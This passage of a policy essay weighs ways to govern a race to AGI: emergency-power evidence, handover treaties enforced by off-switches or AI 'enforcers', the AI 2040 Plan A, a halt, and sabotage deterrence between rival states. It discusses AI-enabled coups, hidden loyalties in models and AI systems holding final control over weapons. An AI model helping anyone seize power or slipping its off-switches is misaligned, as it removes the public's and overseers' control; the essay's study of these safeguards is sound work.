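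*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Lührmann and Rooney described an earlier version of the study in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used ratings from V-Dem, a project that collects the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts, to identify 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. They then compared these cases with records of declared emergencies, accounting for other influences such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy went on to collapse in 86 percent of cases.

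The 75 percent is a relative increase. For example, if a democracy had a 2 percent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, it would have a 3.5 percent chance in a year with an emergency. Most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

Turkey shows how bad the exceptions can be. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. According to Good Authority, his government used these powers to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups. If such a ruler later loses to the opposition, the article adds, the new leaders have less reason to restore the old rules while they are securing their own position. A handover could have the same weakness, because a council that inherited the project's emergency powers might want to keep them.

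Emergency measures can also lead to permanent changes in the law. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India combined emergency measures in 2018 and 2019 with a constitutional change that effectively ended the special status of Jammu and Kashmir.

This evidence doesn't prove that emergency powers cause democracies to decline. A leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, and the crisis itself might do damage. Accounting for wealth and inequality doesn't remove either problem. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version of the study, acknowledged this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse. It put the increase at 59 percent, so the estimate also depends on how the analysis is done.

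Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. He found no link between natural disasters and democratic decline, but did find one for emergencies that governments declared after domestic man-made events. This is limited evidence that emergency powers alone are not enough to damage a democracy, since otherwise decline should also have followed floods and earthquakes. A race to build AGI is man-made but largely foreign, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group, though it resembles the domestic man-made events in giving leaders an opponent to blame.

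*Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* examines 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments since 1816, and does more to isolate cause. Countries that expect conflict may adopt stronger emergency powers, which would make the powers appear to cause conflicts that would have happened anyway. The study therefore relies on differences in the specificity of constitutions, which plausibly affect emergency powers without being a result of conflict. It finds that these powers give leaders an incentive to stir up conflict. A clause in a handover treaty that let leaders stay on during a crisis could likewise give them a reason to start one.

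The legal powers may matter less than what a state builds while it has them. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* finds little solid theory or evidence for the common claim that terrorism leads to democratic decline. It considers emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the rise of populist politics as possible links, and tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If that is right, a law that ended the project's special powers on time would protect little if the enforcement machinery remained.

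This record can also be read as favouring the machinery. Emergency powers are dangerous partly because somebody has to decide to end them, and the person who benefits often has a say. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes clauses that would automatically terminate emergency AI systems, and independent boards that could withdraw permission to use them. A self-enforcing handover is an ambitious version of the same idea. The evidence on emergencies is therefore a better argument against an interim period with no reliable end than against a device that would end it.

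### How much danger the machinery would add

Some of the danger may come whether or not anyone builds a handover device. According to Forethought's essay on path-dependence, AGI-enforced institutions are fairly likely to appear within the lifetimes of people alive today. Forethought's lock-in paper suggests that leaders might want such institutions because AI could bring so much upheaval in a few years that staying safe would require far more stability. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to push armies to automate. If there is an 80 percent chance that someone else will build a powerful enforcer, a project that declines to build one can lower the overall chance by 20 points at most. The project might do more good by building the first one in public, with an end date.

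This reply is reasonable, but it leaves out timing. Davidson and colleagues think safeguards against coups must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with one, and a handover project might produce a commanding enforcer years before anyone else would. The 80 percent also depends on what governments choose to do, and the governments in the project would be among the most influential.

A better reply is that someone who captures a disabling device still can't use it to command anyone. Davidson and colleagues recommend off-switches for autonomous weapons to protect against coups, and want them hard-coded so that they don't depend on a neural network behaving as intended. They also want AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. A project that installed these devices to guarantee a handover would also have much of what it needed to prevent a coup.

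Disabling devices still give their holders some power. If a country's hospitals and power stations depended on the project's AI, whoever could turn it off could make demands. A ruler could also exempt his own systems and disable everyone else's. Both dangers are smaller if the device covers only the project's most advanced systems and nobody can exempt a system without the other key-holders' agreement.

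Having several key-holders protects well against one ambitious leader, as the table shows, but poorly against leaders who all want the same thing. To bring in people with different interests, Davidson and colleagues suggest having legislatures, courts and allied countries oversee a centralized project. They also suggest requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Peltz's work gives this approach some support, since he found abuse of emergency powers less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

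The machinery would add little danger if it could only disable the project's AI and expired once the council had control. People who would lose from a deal among leaders would also need to hold some of the keys. Independent experts, with AI about as capable as the project's own, would have to examine the enforcer before anyone sealed it. Enough human soldiers and officials would have to remain to prevent anyone from ruling through the machinery alone. The project can't ensure this last condition by itself, because the pressure to automate armies comes from outside the project.

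A commanding enforcer is much harder to justify. It must be able to defeat the host's army, and anything that can do that could probably govern the host's people. Its safety would then depend on the inspectors finding every hidden loyalty and the drafters making no serious mistake. Davidson and colleagues believe that countermeasures could make the risk of AI-enabled coups very low if work on them begins immediately, but they admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them while taking power.

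## The case for keeping power divided instead

Leaders need to promise a handover only if their project will give them overwhelming power. As in the earlier example of a host and a rival, a large shift in power gives the weaker side reason to attack, but both sides can remain at peace if the shift is small. Several writers therefore want governments to keep the shift small, so that nobody has to trust a much stronger side to behave well.

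In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh complains that people propose a Manhattan Project, a CERN or an Intelsat for AI without much discussion of how the world would get out of it. He sees four ways an American race for a commanding lead could end, and he likes none of them. The United States could impose its will on everyone else, or hand control early to AI that might be misaligned. China could anticipate either outcome and escalate, perhaps to a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal after years of hostile chip production, when there would be more chips to locate and more at stake. He would rather they started planning the deal now.

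### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, what the group thinks governments should do. In this scenario, which the group calls Plan A, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the group gives anything like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

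The deal starts with chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and that the two governments have power over nearly all of these companies. The governments could order the factories to sell only to licensed buyers and send inspectors to check. They would find existing chips through sales records and the power consumption of large data centres, which the group estimates would locate 98.5 percent of them. These chips and all new ones would go to sites where the other country's auditors could see how they were being used.

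The group calculates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to turn it into a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the giant data centres to do it in a few months, and should therefore fear the present race even more. That is a fair reply to people who prefer racing, but it doesn't make the hidden cluster any less dangerous to the deal. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still quite uncertain.

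Plan A leaves AI development to private companies in several countries instead of a central project. The companies work under a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, which the two governments raise together. They must publish their training methods and research activity, but they keep the weights private so that terrorists can't remove the safeguards. Publication helps slower companies catch up and lets outside experts look for secret loyalties. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, the governments stop raising the ceiling and put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

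Kokotajlo thinks that going slowly does much to keep power divided. A company six months behind can still compete when progress is gradual, but during an intelligence explosion the same gap could leave it unable to catch up.

Countries would go on building data centres under the ceiling, so if the deal collapsed they could race much faster than before. To deter this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country's new chips would stop working unless the other kept sending them a code. As a cruder backup, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could seize them, and China would build its own in Canada. Kokotajlo assumes that staff who saw soldiers coming would destroy the chips themselves.

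### An AI with the last word on weapons

In the story, once researchers are very sure that AI is aligned, around 2040, governments give it the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of causing a catastrophe. Presidents and party leaders still run ordinary policy. In Alexander's example, a leader attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch, but the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

This is itself a lock-in, because it protects people only if later leaders can't take the weapons back. It also looks much like the enforcer of a centralized project. An AI that only refuses launches is a disabling device, but Alexander expects this AI to remove the risks of cheating and of a broken deal too. Refusing launches wouldn't be enough for that, so the AI might have to stop a government from building something, which means giving orders.

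Governments would at least have had a decade to test AI before this step, with systems from several companies and countries to check one another. They would also face no deadline, since Kokotajlo says they could extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. But a centralized project's handover enforcer can expire when the council takes control, while the machine in Plan A has no such end point. Anyone who opposes a centralized project because it needs a machine that nobody can overrule should also oppose the last step of Plan A, though not necessarily the ten years before it.

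### Would anyone destroy the computers?

Until that last step, the deal depends on people being willing to carry out a threat, and Tom Davidson doubts they would be. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing stock of computers to flammable material that people pile up while a fire burns outside their city. Under Plan A, the world has about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day by 2040 (625 times faster).

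Inspectors might not notice a breach in that time, or soldiers might not reach the data centres. Davidson worries most that a rival state could act but would choose not to. Under nuclear deterrence, each side spares the other's cities because it would lose its own. By the same reasoning, China would spare American data centres to protect its own, which is what an American leader who wanted to cheat would hope for.

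Carrying out the threat might not help China. In the scenario, it has 20 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. But each country keeps some computers in storage, safe from the other, and the United States has ten times as many of these. If both sides destroyed everything they could reach, China would go from more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much. The United States might also have copied the weights of its new AI to a safe place beforehand.

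The threat can fail if China would lose more than it gained by carrying it out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would lose 100 under American domination, and that destroying the computers after a breach would lower the chance of domination from 90 percent to 60 percent. Destroying them would then reduce China's expected loss by 30. If China would lose 20 by doing so, it will go ahead. If its economy has come to depend on AI so much that it would lose 40, it will let the breach pass, and the United States can predict this. Davidson expects the loss to be enormous, because preventing a quick recovery would mean destroying chip factories and robots too, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

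Kokotajlo accepts that destroying the computers would cause huge losses. He wants the losses to be huge, because otherwise countries would threaten each other's computers over a tariff. He argues that a frightened enough country would accept them, and that if none would, the danger probably isn't so great. But in the example, China refuses to accept them despite a 90 percent chance of domination, because doing so wouldn't lower that chance enough. His argument is stronger for the early years, when destroying the computers would cause smaller losses and do more to stop the cheat.

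As a possible fix, Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a breach, without asking a human. That would bring back the automatic enforcer that divided power was supposed to make unnecessary, and a false alarm could wreck two economies. He leans towards instead banning new data centres and chip factories at first and letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but points out that an algorithm, unlike a computer, can't be destroyed once it has been invented.

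### Who decides, and who watches

Suppose a Chinese company tries a new way of training AI that American scientists think is dangerous and Chinese regulators think is safe. Critics object that Plan A has no procedure for settling this. It explains at length how the two countries would see each other's research and destroy each other's computers, but says little about the steps between the two. Treaties usually include rules for resolving disputes, and without them a government might not want to put its economy at a rival's mercy.

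Kokotajlo expects the countries to bargain. They would use ordinary diplomatic pressure over moderate worries and resort to destruction only over terrifying ones. He concedes that the scenario "sort of handwave[s]" over the negotiations and how much power each country gets, but thinks the result would still be much better than a secret race. He may be right, but MacAskill's draft treaty at least specifies who votes and how many votes a decision needs.

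Another objection is that governments could use inspection for repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's complaint that the plan would catch countries that broke the deal but do little to prevent governments from abusing it. He is particularly concerned about taps on data centre networks. The response argues that an American president can already commandeer an AI company through the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* also rejects the charge that tracking chips would create a global panopticon.

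The reply is more convincing about research, which would be public, than about private use of AI. If AI runs most of the economy, data centres will handle most people's plans, letters and business. Plan A would guarantee that no records are kept of such use on the equivalent of only 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while allowing as many as 100 billion to run without that guarantee. The two governments could also drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the plan, because neither needs those rules to check on the other, and their leaders might prefer to do so. Kokotajlo thinks transparency would make it much harder for a president to become a dictator, but he doesn't think it would be enough to stop one who wanted to. So Plan A protects the two countries from each other better than it protects their citizens from their own leaders.

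### What Washington would have to give up

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that two governments can both fear losing control of AI and still lack a workable bargain, because they may disagree about who should stay ahead. He thinks Plan A avoids this disagreement by giving China much of what it would want. Davidson notes that under the plan China would nearly catch up in computing power and fully catch up in algorithms, leaving it much better placed to win a race if the deal broke down.

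Kokotajlo replies that most Americans would gain too. Ordinary citizens and soldiers have reason to fear a president or chief executive who commands an army of superintelligent AI, and even a president might lose a power struggle with the executives. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's claim that the deal would benefit anyone worried about concentrated power, except the people who would otherwise end up with it. In the scenario's forecast, the leading AI companies strongly oppose the deal.

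That exception is a serious problem, because some of those people would decide whether to sign. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal because it is ahead, but he thinks Chinese leaders will also refuse as long as they believe time is on their side. Aarne and Petrie's model of a confident leader suggests the same difficulty. Under Plan A, such a leader would have to give up its lead now, rather than give up power later as it would under a promised handover. That would reassure China more but be harder for Washington to accept.

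### Stopping altogether

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, have drafted an international agreement that goes further. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development until it could continue safely, while people kept using existing safe AI. The agreement would restrict dangerous research and cap the computation that anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them.

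In a comment quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He still prefers a halt, because he expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers and then push ahead. A halt also requires fewer difficult judgments, since regulators mostly have to find out whether somebody is training a more capable model, while under Plan A they have to keep deciding whether one would be safe.

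The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a halt but doubts that it would last. In its scenario, the group cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which fell apart after thirty years, and argues that it is better to race sooner under good conditions than later in chaos.

A halt also has to deal with better algorithms. Alexander warns that a university's hardware may eventually be enough to train AI that now requires a city-sized data centre. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after four years developers could stay within a fixed computing limit and still train AI that would once have needed 81 times as much computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or suppress research into better algorithms.

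Suppressing research creates another opportunity to cheat. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed that Chinese and American officials sit in each other's laboratories and keep discoveries secret. Another replied that if someone then found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would have it, and either could run it without the other knowing.

### Limits agreed among companies

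OpenAI's leaders have proposed something less drastic. In November, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to adopt shared limits and measure their models by perplexity. A week later, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to have safeguards in place before each step up.

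Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Labs could agree not to go below a certain score until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

A lab could respect a limit on perplexity alone and still pull ahead, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies that distrusted one another would need a better measure and someone to check the results.

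### What each side has to believe

| Arrangement | What a worried party has to believe | When the temptation to cheat is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized project with a handover | The host will give up overwhelming power, or something will force it to | At the end, when everyone else is weakest |
| Plan A | Rivals won't secretly break through the ceiling, or someone will destroy their computers if they do | Later in the deal, as computers accumulate |
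| Halt | No government will secretly train a forbidden model, for as long as the halt lasts | After algorithms have made hidden training cheap |
| Limits among companies | Competitors will report honestly and stop at each limit | Near a limit, with a competitor close behind |

Dividing power still requires some trust in future conduct. Alexander describes Plan A as a deal that should work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. But each side must believe that the other will punish cheating, even if doing so would harm it enormously. The commitment problem under Plan A is therefore whether a rival would carry out its threat, rather than whether the host of a centralized project would keep its promise to hand over power.

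That is still an improvement in the early years. A government that catches its rival cheating in the second year of Plan A has its own AI companies and an army that can still fight, whereas under a monopoly it may have nothing left to bargain with if it learns in the fifth year that the host won't hand over power.

Divided power has to last longer, though. If any arrangement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, a five-year interim period has about a 23 percent chance of failing, a ten-year Plan A about 40 percent and a 25-year halt about 72 percent. But these failures wouldn't be equally bad. After a failed halt, countries would have better algorithms but no large stockpile of new computers, and they could probably still resist one another. If Plan A failed and nobody destroyed the computers, one side might win the race within days. If the interim period failed because the host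 refused to hand over power, the host would already have won.

A government that mainly fears domination has good reason to prefer a halt, or Plan A with few new data centres, if it can get either. Both require Washington and Beijing to agree first. A host country could start a centralized project without its rival's consent, but the rival could attack the project before it was finished.

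## Would rival states hold back from sabotage or attack?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the sabotage they forecast between great powers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They adapted the name in 2025 from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate and destroy it. Mazarr sets out their reasoning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A government that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would fear for its survival, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and the AI itself would be the threat if it didn't. Other governments would therefore try to disable the project, and a government that foresaw this would hesitate to start one.

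The same logic applies whichever country is ahead. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that if Beijing were on the brink of superintelligence, Washington might well threaten China's data centres with cyberattacks, so Americans should expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to make the same threat if the United States were ahead.

A centralized project looks very much like the bid for monopoly that these writers expect rivals to punish. A handover commitment would have to convince those rivals that the project was not making such a bid.

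Delaney lists what China might do, from mildest to most severe. It could launch cyberattacks on training runs, secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, or assassinate leading researchers. It could also fire conventional missiles at data centres, use small nuclear weapons against them, or explode nuclear weapons high above the United States to wreck electronics across the continent. He thinks the most severe actions are much less likely than the mildest.

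### Could a rival carry out the threat?

Several researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that often works on defence, think MAIM wouldn't work. Mazarr repeats objections he first made with Rehman and Mueller in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Spies would rarely know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious moment to strike. A country that finished its superintelligence before being attacked could use it to stop the attack. Each side would also watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could set off a war.

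Delaney collects some replies. Computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to sabotage. China could also hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States afraid to use its own AI for military purposes. A threat can also deter when its limits are unclear. Russia doesn't know exactly which drone flight would make a NATO country open fire, but it is probably more careful than it would be if no NATO country would ever do so.

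These replies make a better case for sabotage than for missiles. Delaney notes that if China fired a conventional missile at the American mainland, Americans apparently couldn't tell that it wasn't nuclear. A limited strike could therefore start the war that China was trying to avoid.

Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He doubts that they trust each other enough for promises alone to work, so he would also have the United States keep up in AI, improve its intelligence gathering, and make its data centres and society much harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want an AI industry that could survive an attack, along with ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They don't aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

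Some of this protection would make a handover harder to verify. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, but inspectors can't verify a handover if the host may have hidden data centres. The host could still strengthen sites that everyone knows about. Delaney suggests almost the opposite for people who want MAIM to work. They could build data centres far from cities, so that sabotage kills fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on.

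*AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses "restraint" in a different sense. It recommends fewer military commitments and more trade, and argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States. An American government that thought this way might frighten Beijing less. But the strategy also calls for heavy investment in American AI and makes no promise about how the United States would use a decisive lead, so Beijing could still worry about American power even if it trusted American intentions more.

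### How likely is an attack?

Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will work as its proponents predict.

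The first two figures alone imply a 42 percent chance of serious sabotage. They also imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States continues anyway, the outcome that seems most likely to start a larger war.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) are much less worried. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is "low in absolute terms". Their estimate and Delaney's can both be right, because his 42 percent also covers events short of war, such as a cyberattack that ruins six months of work.

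Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This should worry anyone planning a centralized project, because the host might attack a rival that was about to end its monopoly. Most discussion of reassurance assumes instead that the rival might attack the host. MacAskill's draft treaty would limit training outside the project, and a host might be tempted to enforce that limit with bombs if trade penalties failed.

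One encouraging precedent is that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. A handover commitment might make such restraint easier, since a host that has to give up its monopoly on a fixed date gains less by fighting for it. But the council that took over could face the same temptation to attack, unless the handover ended the monopoly instead of transferring it to the council.

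### When an imperfect promise is enough

The condition that Patell and Guest give for waiting when leaders might change also fits a rival's whole fear of the project. The rival attacks if

chance of being crushed × loss from being crushed > cost of attacking.

An adversary could be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use that advantage to crush others. The adversary's chance of being crushed is the product of these three probabilities.

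In an example with invented numbers, the rival would lose 100 if it were crushed and 10 if it attacked. It will therefore attack if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 10 percent.

| What the rival believes | Dominance is possible | The host will achieve it | The host would abuse it | Expected loss | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15 | Yes |
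| A promise that halves the fear of abuse | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 7.5 | No |
| The same promise, but the host is certain to dominate | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 25 | Yes |

In the second row, the rival holds back even though it still sees a one in four chance that a dominant host would break its word. It would hold back at any chance up to one in three. In the third row, the rival no longer doubts that the host will dominate, and it would hold back only if it put the chance of abuse at 10 percent or less.

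The rival might also expect the advantage to be temporary, because it could catch up later. If that reduced its loss from 100 to 60, its expected loss without any promise would be 9, and it wouldn't attack.

Even without a promise, abuse may be less likely than a frightened rival assumes. Delaney points out that a United States able to defeat China might still decide not to, because it would lose trade, divert resources from a booming economy and put American cities at risk from any surviving Chinese missiles. But it might also want to weaken China while it could, and a handover would set a deadline for doing so.

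The example also shows which attacks a promise could prevent. Lowering the expected loss from 15 to 7.5 changes the rival's decision only about attacks in which it would lose between 7.5 and 15. If the rival would lose 2 from a deniable cyberattack, it will go ahead unless it puts the chance of abuse below about 7 percent. If it would lose 50 from open war, it won't start one even without a promise. So an imperfect promise would do little to prevent hacking, and may not be needed to prevent a nuclear strike. It would matter most for actions in between, such as sabotage serious enough to risk retaliation.

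This assumes an attack would remove the danger. If it had only an even chance of doing so, the rival without a promise would gain just 7.5 by attacking and would not attack. The host could also prevent an attack by protecting its data centres or threatening to retaliate, which is roughly what the RAND researchers recommend. But the rival would be just as afraid as before, so it would have reason to look for an easier target.

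Taiwan could be that target, since its factories make nearly all the most advanced chips. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks China's most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the company that owns those factories. China might not need to invade. Following the scholar Eyck Freymann, Ferguson suggests that it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to resist. If China lost 5 instead of 10 from such a move, and the move worked as well, the promise in the second row would fail, because China would hold back only if it put the chance of abuse at no more than one in six. Beijing also wants Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, which a handover would not change.

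### What Beijing seems to think

The three chances in the table are the rival's estimates, so much depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports of official Chinese views, Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They expected gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that doubts about whether large language models can lead to superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States. People with those doubts would estimate the first chance in the table as low.

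Ferguson, writing four months after Mazarr, thinks Beijing must feel considerable insecurity. The American government had declared that it wanted global AI dominance, and Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in software that much of the world relies on. The United States would have this ability at least six months before China. Ferguson compares the situation to the late 1940s and thinks Xi might reasonably suspect that the United States will strike before China finishes its military build-up.

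Ferguson offers little evidence from Chinese officials. He quotes an article in which Chen Yixin, the head of State Security, calls for more research into the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic national assets. The quoted passage shows that a senior official takes the risks seriously, but it doesn't mention an American monopoly or a plan to prevent one. The rest is Ferguson's inference about what a sensible leader in Xi's position would fear.

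*The Manhattan Trap* gives other reasons for China to worry. Chinese strategists value a form of nuclear stability that depends on both sides remaining vulnerable, and an American superintelligence could end it. The paper also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hoped that democracies could use AI to gain military superiority and bring about an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the phrase is likely to worry the Chinese Communist Party.

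Beijing may not distinguish sharply between a government project and private companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. These military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If officials think the same way, a centralized project might alarm them less than Americans would expect. But a promise that bound only the project would leave them worrying about what American companies did outside it.

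A promise also has to address the loss that a rival fears. When Delaney writes of China losing nearly all its power, he means either that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. A promise of restraint would not prevent the second, but a handover could help if it gave China a real share of control. Washington has not offered this, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond.

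### When the promise raises the alarm

A promise may be dangerous if the rival isn't yet afraid. Suppose Chinese leaders doubt that AI can bring dominance and put the three chances at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Their expected loss is 9, so they hold back. Then the United States announces a treaty with split keys, off-switches and a date for giving up control of the world's most powerful AI. Chinese analysts conclude that the Americans have evidence that AI can bring dominance, and the first two chances rise to 0.6 and 0.7. The promise halves the third, to 0.3. The announcement has raised the expected loss to 12.6, so Chinese leaders attack even though they partly believe the promise.

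Patell and Guest think the benefits of new American rules for AI weapons probably outweigh the alarm they might cause, because such rules are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming. The Pentagon could just as easily adopt them because it expects useful but less powerful weapons. A commitment to hand over power is stronger evidence, since a government has little reason to make one unless it thinks it might gain overwhelming power.

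How much this matters depends on what the rival already knows. Delaney expects China to follow American AI projects closely through espionage, and a government could hardly claim most of its country's frontier computing power unnoticed. By the time the promise was announced, the project itself would have caused most of the alarm, and the promise would add little to it. Announcing the project and the promise together seems safer than starting the project and offering reassurance later, when the rival may already have decided what to do. Announcing the promise before the project could also work if several countries made the same promise as a matter of routine.

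The host may not find out whether the promise worked until it is too late. Patell and Guest recommend regular talks partly to give the host a chance to learn whether the other side is reassured or considering an attack.

### Machinery that arrives too late

According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a rival has to attack before the other side completes its superintelligence, because if an attack could still succeed afterwards, the AI would not have given a decisive advantage. The mechanisms for handing over power may not be ready by the time the rival has to decide. Patell and Guest report that chips with built-in guarantees, one of the more concrete proposals, might take several years to develop.

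The same example shows how sure a rival must be that a promised enforcer will be ready in time. Suppose a working enforcer would lower the chance of abuse to 10 percent, while a failed one would leave it at 50 percent. If the first two chances are still 0.5 and 0.6, the rival will wait as long as it sees at least a 42 percent chance that the enforcer will be ready. If rapid progress by the project raises those two chances to 0.9 each, the rival will need to be at least 94 percent sure.

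So the same half-built machinery for handing over power might satisfy a rival in the first year but not in the third, even if the engineers were on schedule. The host could avoid this by not starting a larger training run until inspectors had approved the next part of the machinery. It would have to accept the delay, even if the machinery proved much harder to build than the AI.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, without any single moment that lets one country dominate. If he is right, a rival would have less reason to attack at any particular time, and engineers would have longer to test an enforcer. Kreps and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself. A handover commitment would have to reassure rivals during both periods.

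### A temporary monopoly may still be too much

Even if the promise were kept, the rival would first spend perhaps five years facing a country with overwhelming power. It might have to accept that country's terms on trade or Taiwan, and anything it lost might be hard to recover. The calculations so far leave out these harms. The Soviet Union had similar objections to a temporary American monopoly when it opposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946.

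Suppose the rival counts such an interim period as a loss of 20, even if the host leaves on time. It still puts the chance that the host will achieve dominance at 0.3, and the chance that a dominant host would abuse it at 0.25. Its expected loss is

0.3 × (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20) = 12.

The promise that was good enough before now fails, because the rival would lose only 10 by attacking. It would hold back only if it put the chance of abuse at about 17 percent or less, compared with 33 percent before. If it would lose more than about 33 from the interim period itself, it would attack even if it were certain that the host would hand over power on the agreed day.

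Rivals will also differ in how much they will tolerate. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because it can't compete in AI. China can hope to catch up or steal the model weights, but for Russia an attack may be the only way to prevent foreign dominance. So a treaty that satisfied China could still leave the project exposed to Russian attack.

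Shortening the interim period or giving rivals some control from the first day would reduce the loss. China would have less to fear from a five-year monopoly if it had a switch to turn off the AI when the host broke the rules. But China could also use the switch during a trade dispute, and Washington would be very reluctant to let China have one. MacAskill's treaty gives off-switches only to the founding members, which don't include China or Russia, so either country could stop the AI only by sabotaging it.

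## Would the promise slow the race?

A rival that decides not to sabotage the project can still try to finish first. How hard it tries depends on how much better winning is than losing. If the winner will rule the loser, the difference is enormous. A handover that both sides believe in reduces the difference, because the winner keeps less power and the loser gets more. Forethought's power-sharing example showed why two states might want to divide power this way. A simple contest can show how the prospect of that division would change their behaviour before either has won.

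Suppose that two equal racers compete for 100, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effort. If both spend 10, an eleventh unit raises a racer's chance from 50 to about 52.4 percent. That is worth 2.4 and costs 1, so both keep spending more. Once both spend 25, another unit adds only about one percentage point and barely pays for itself. In general, a racer stops when

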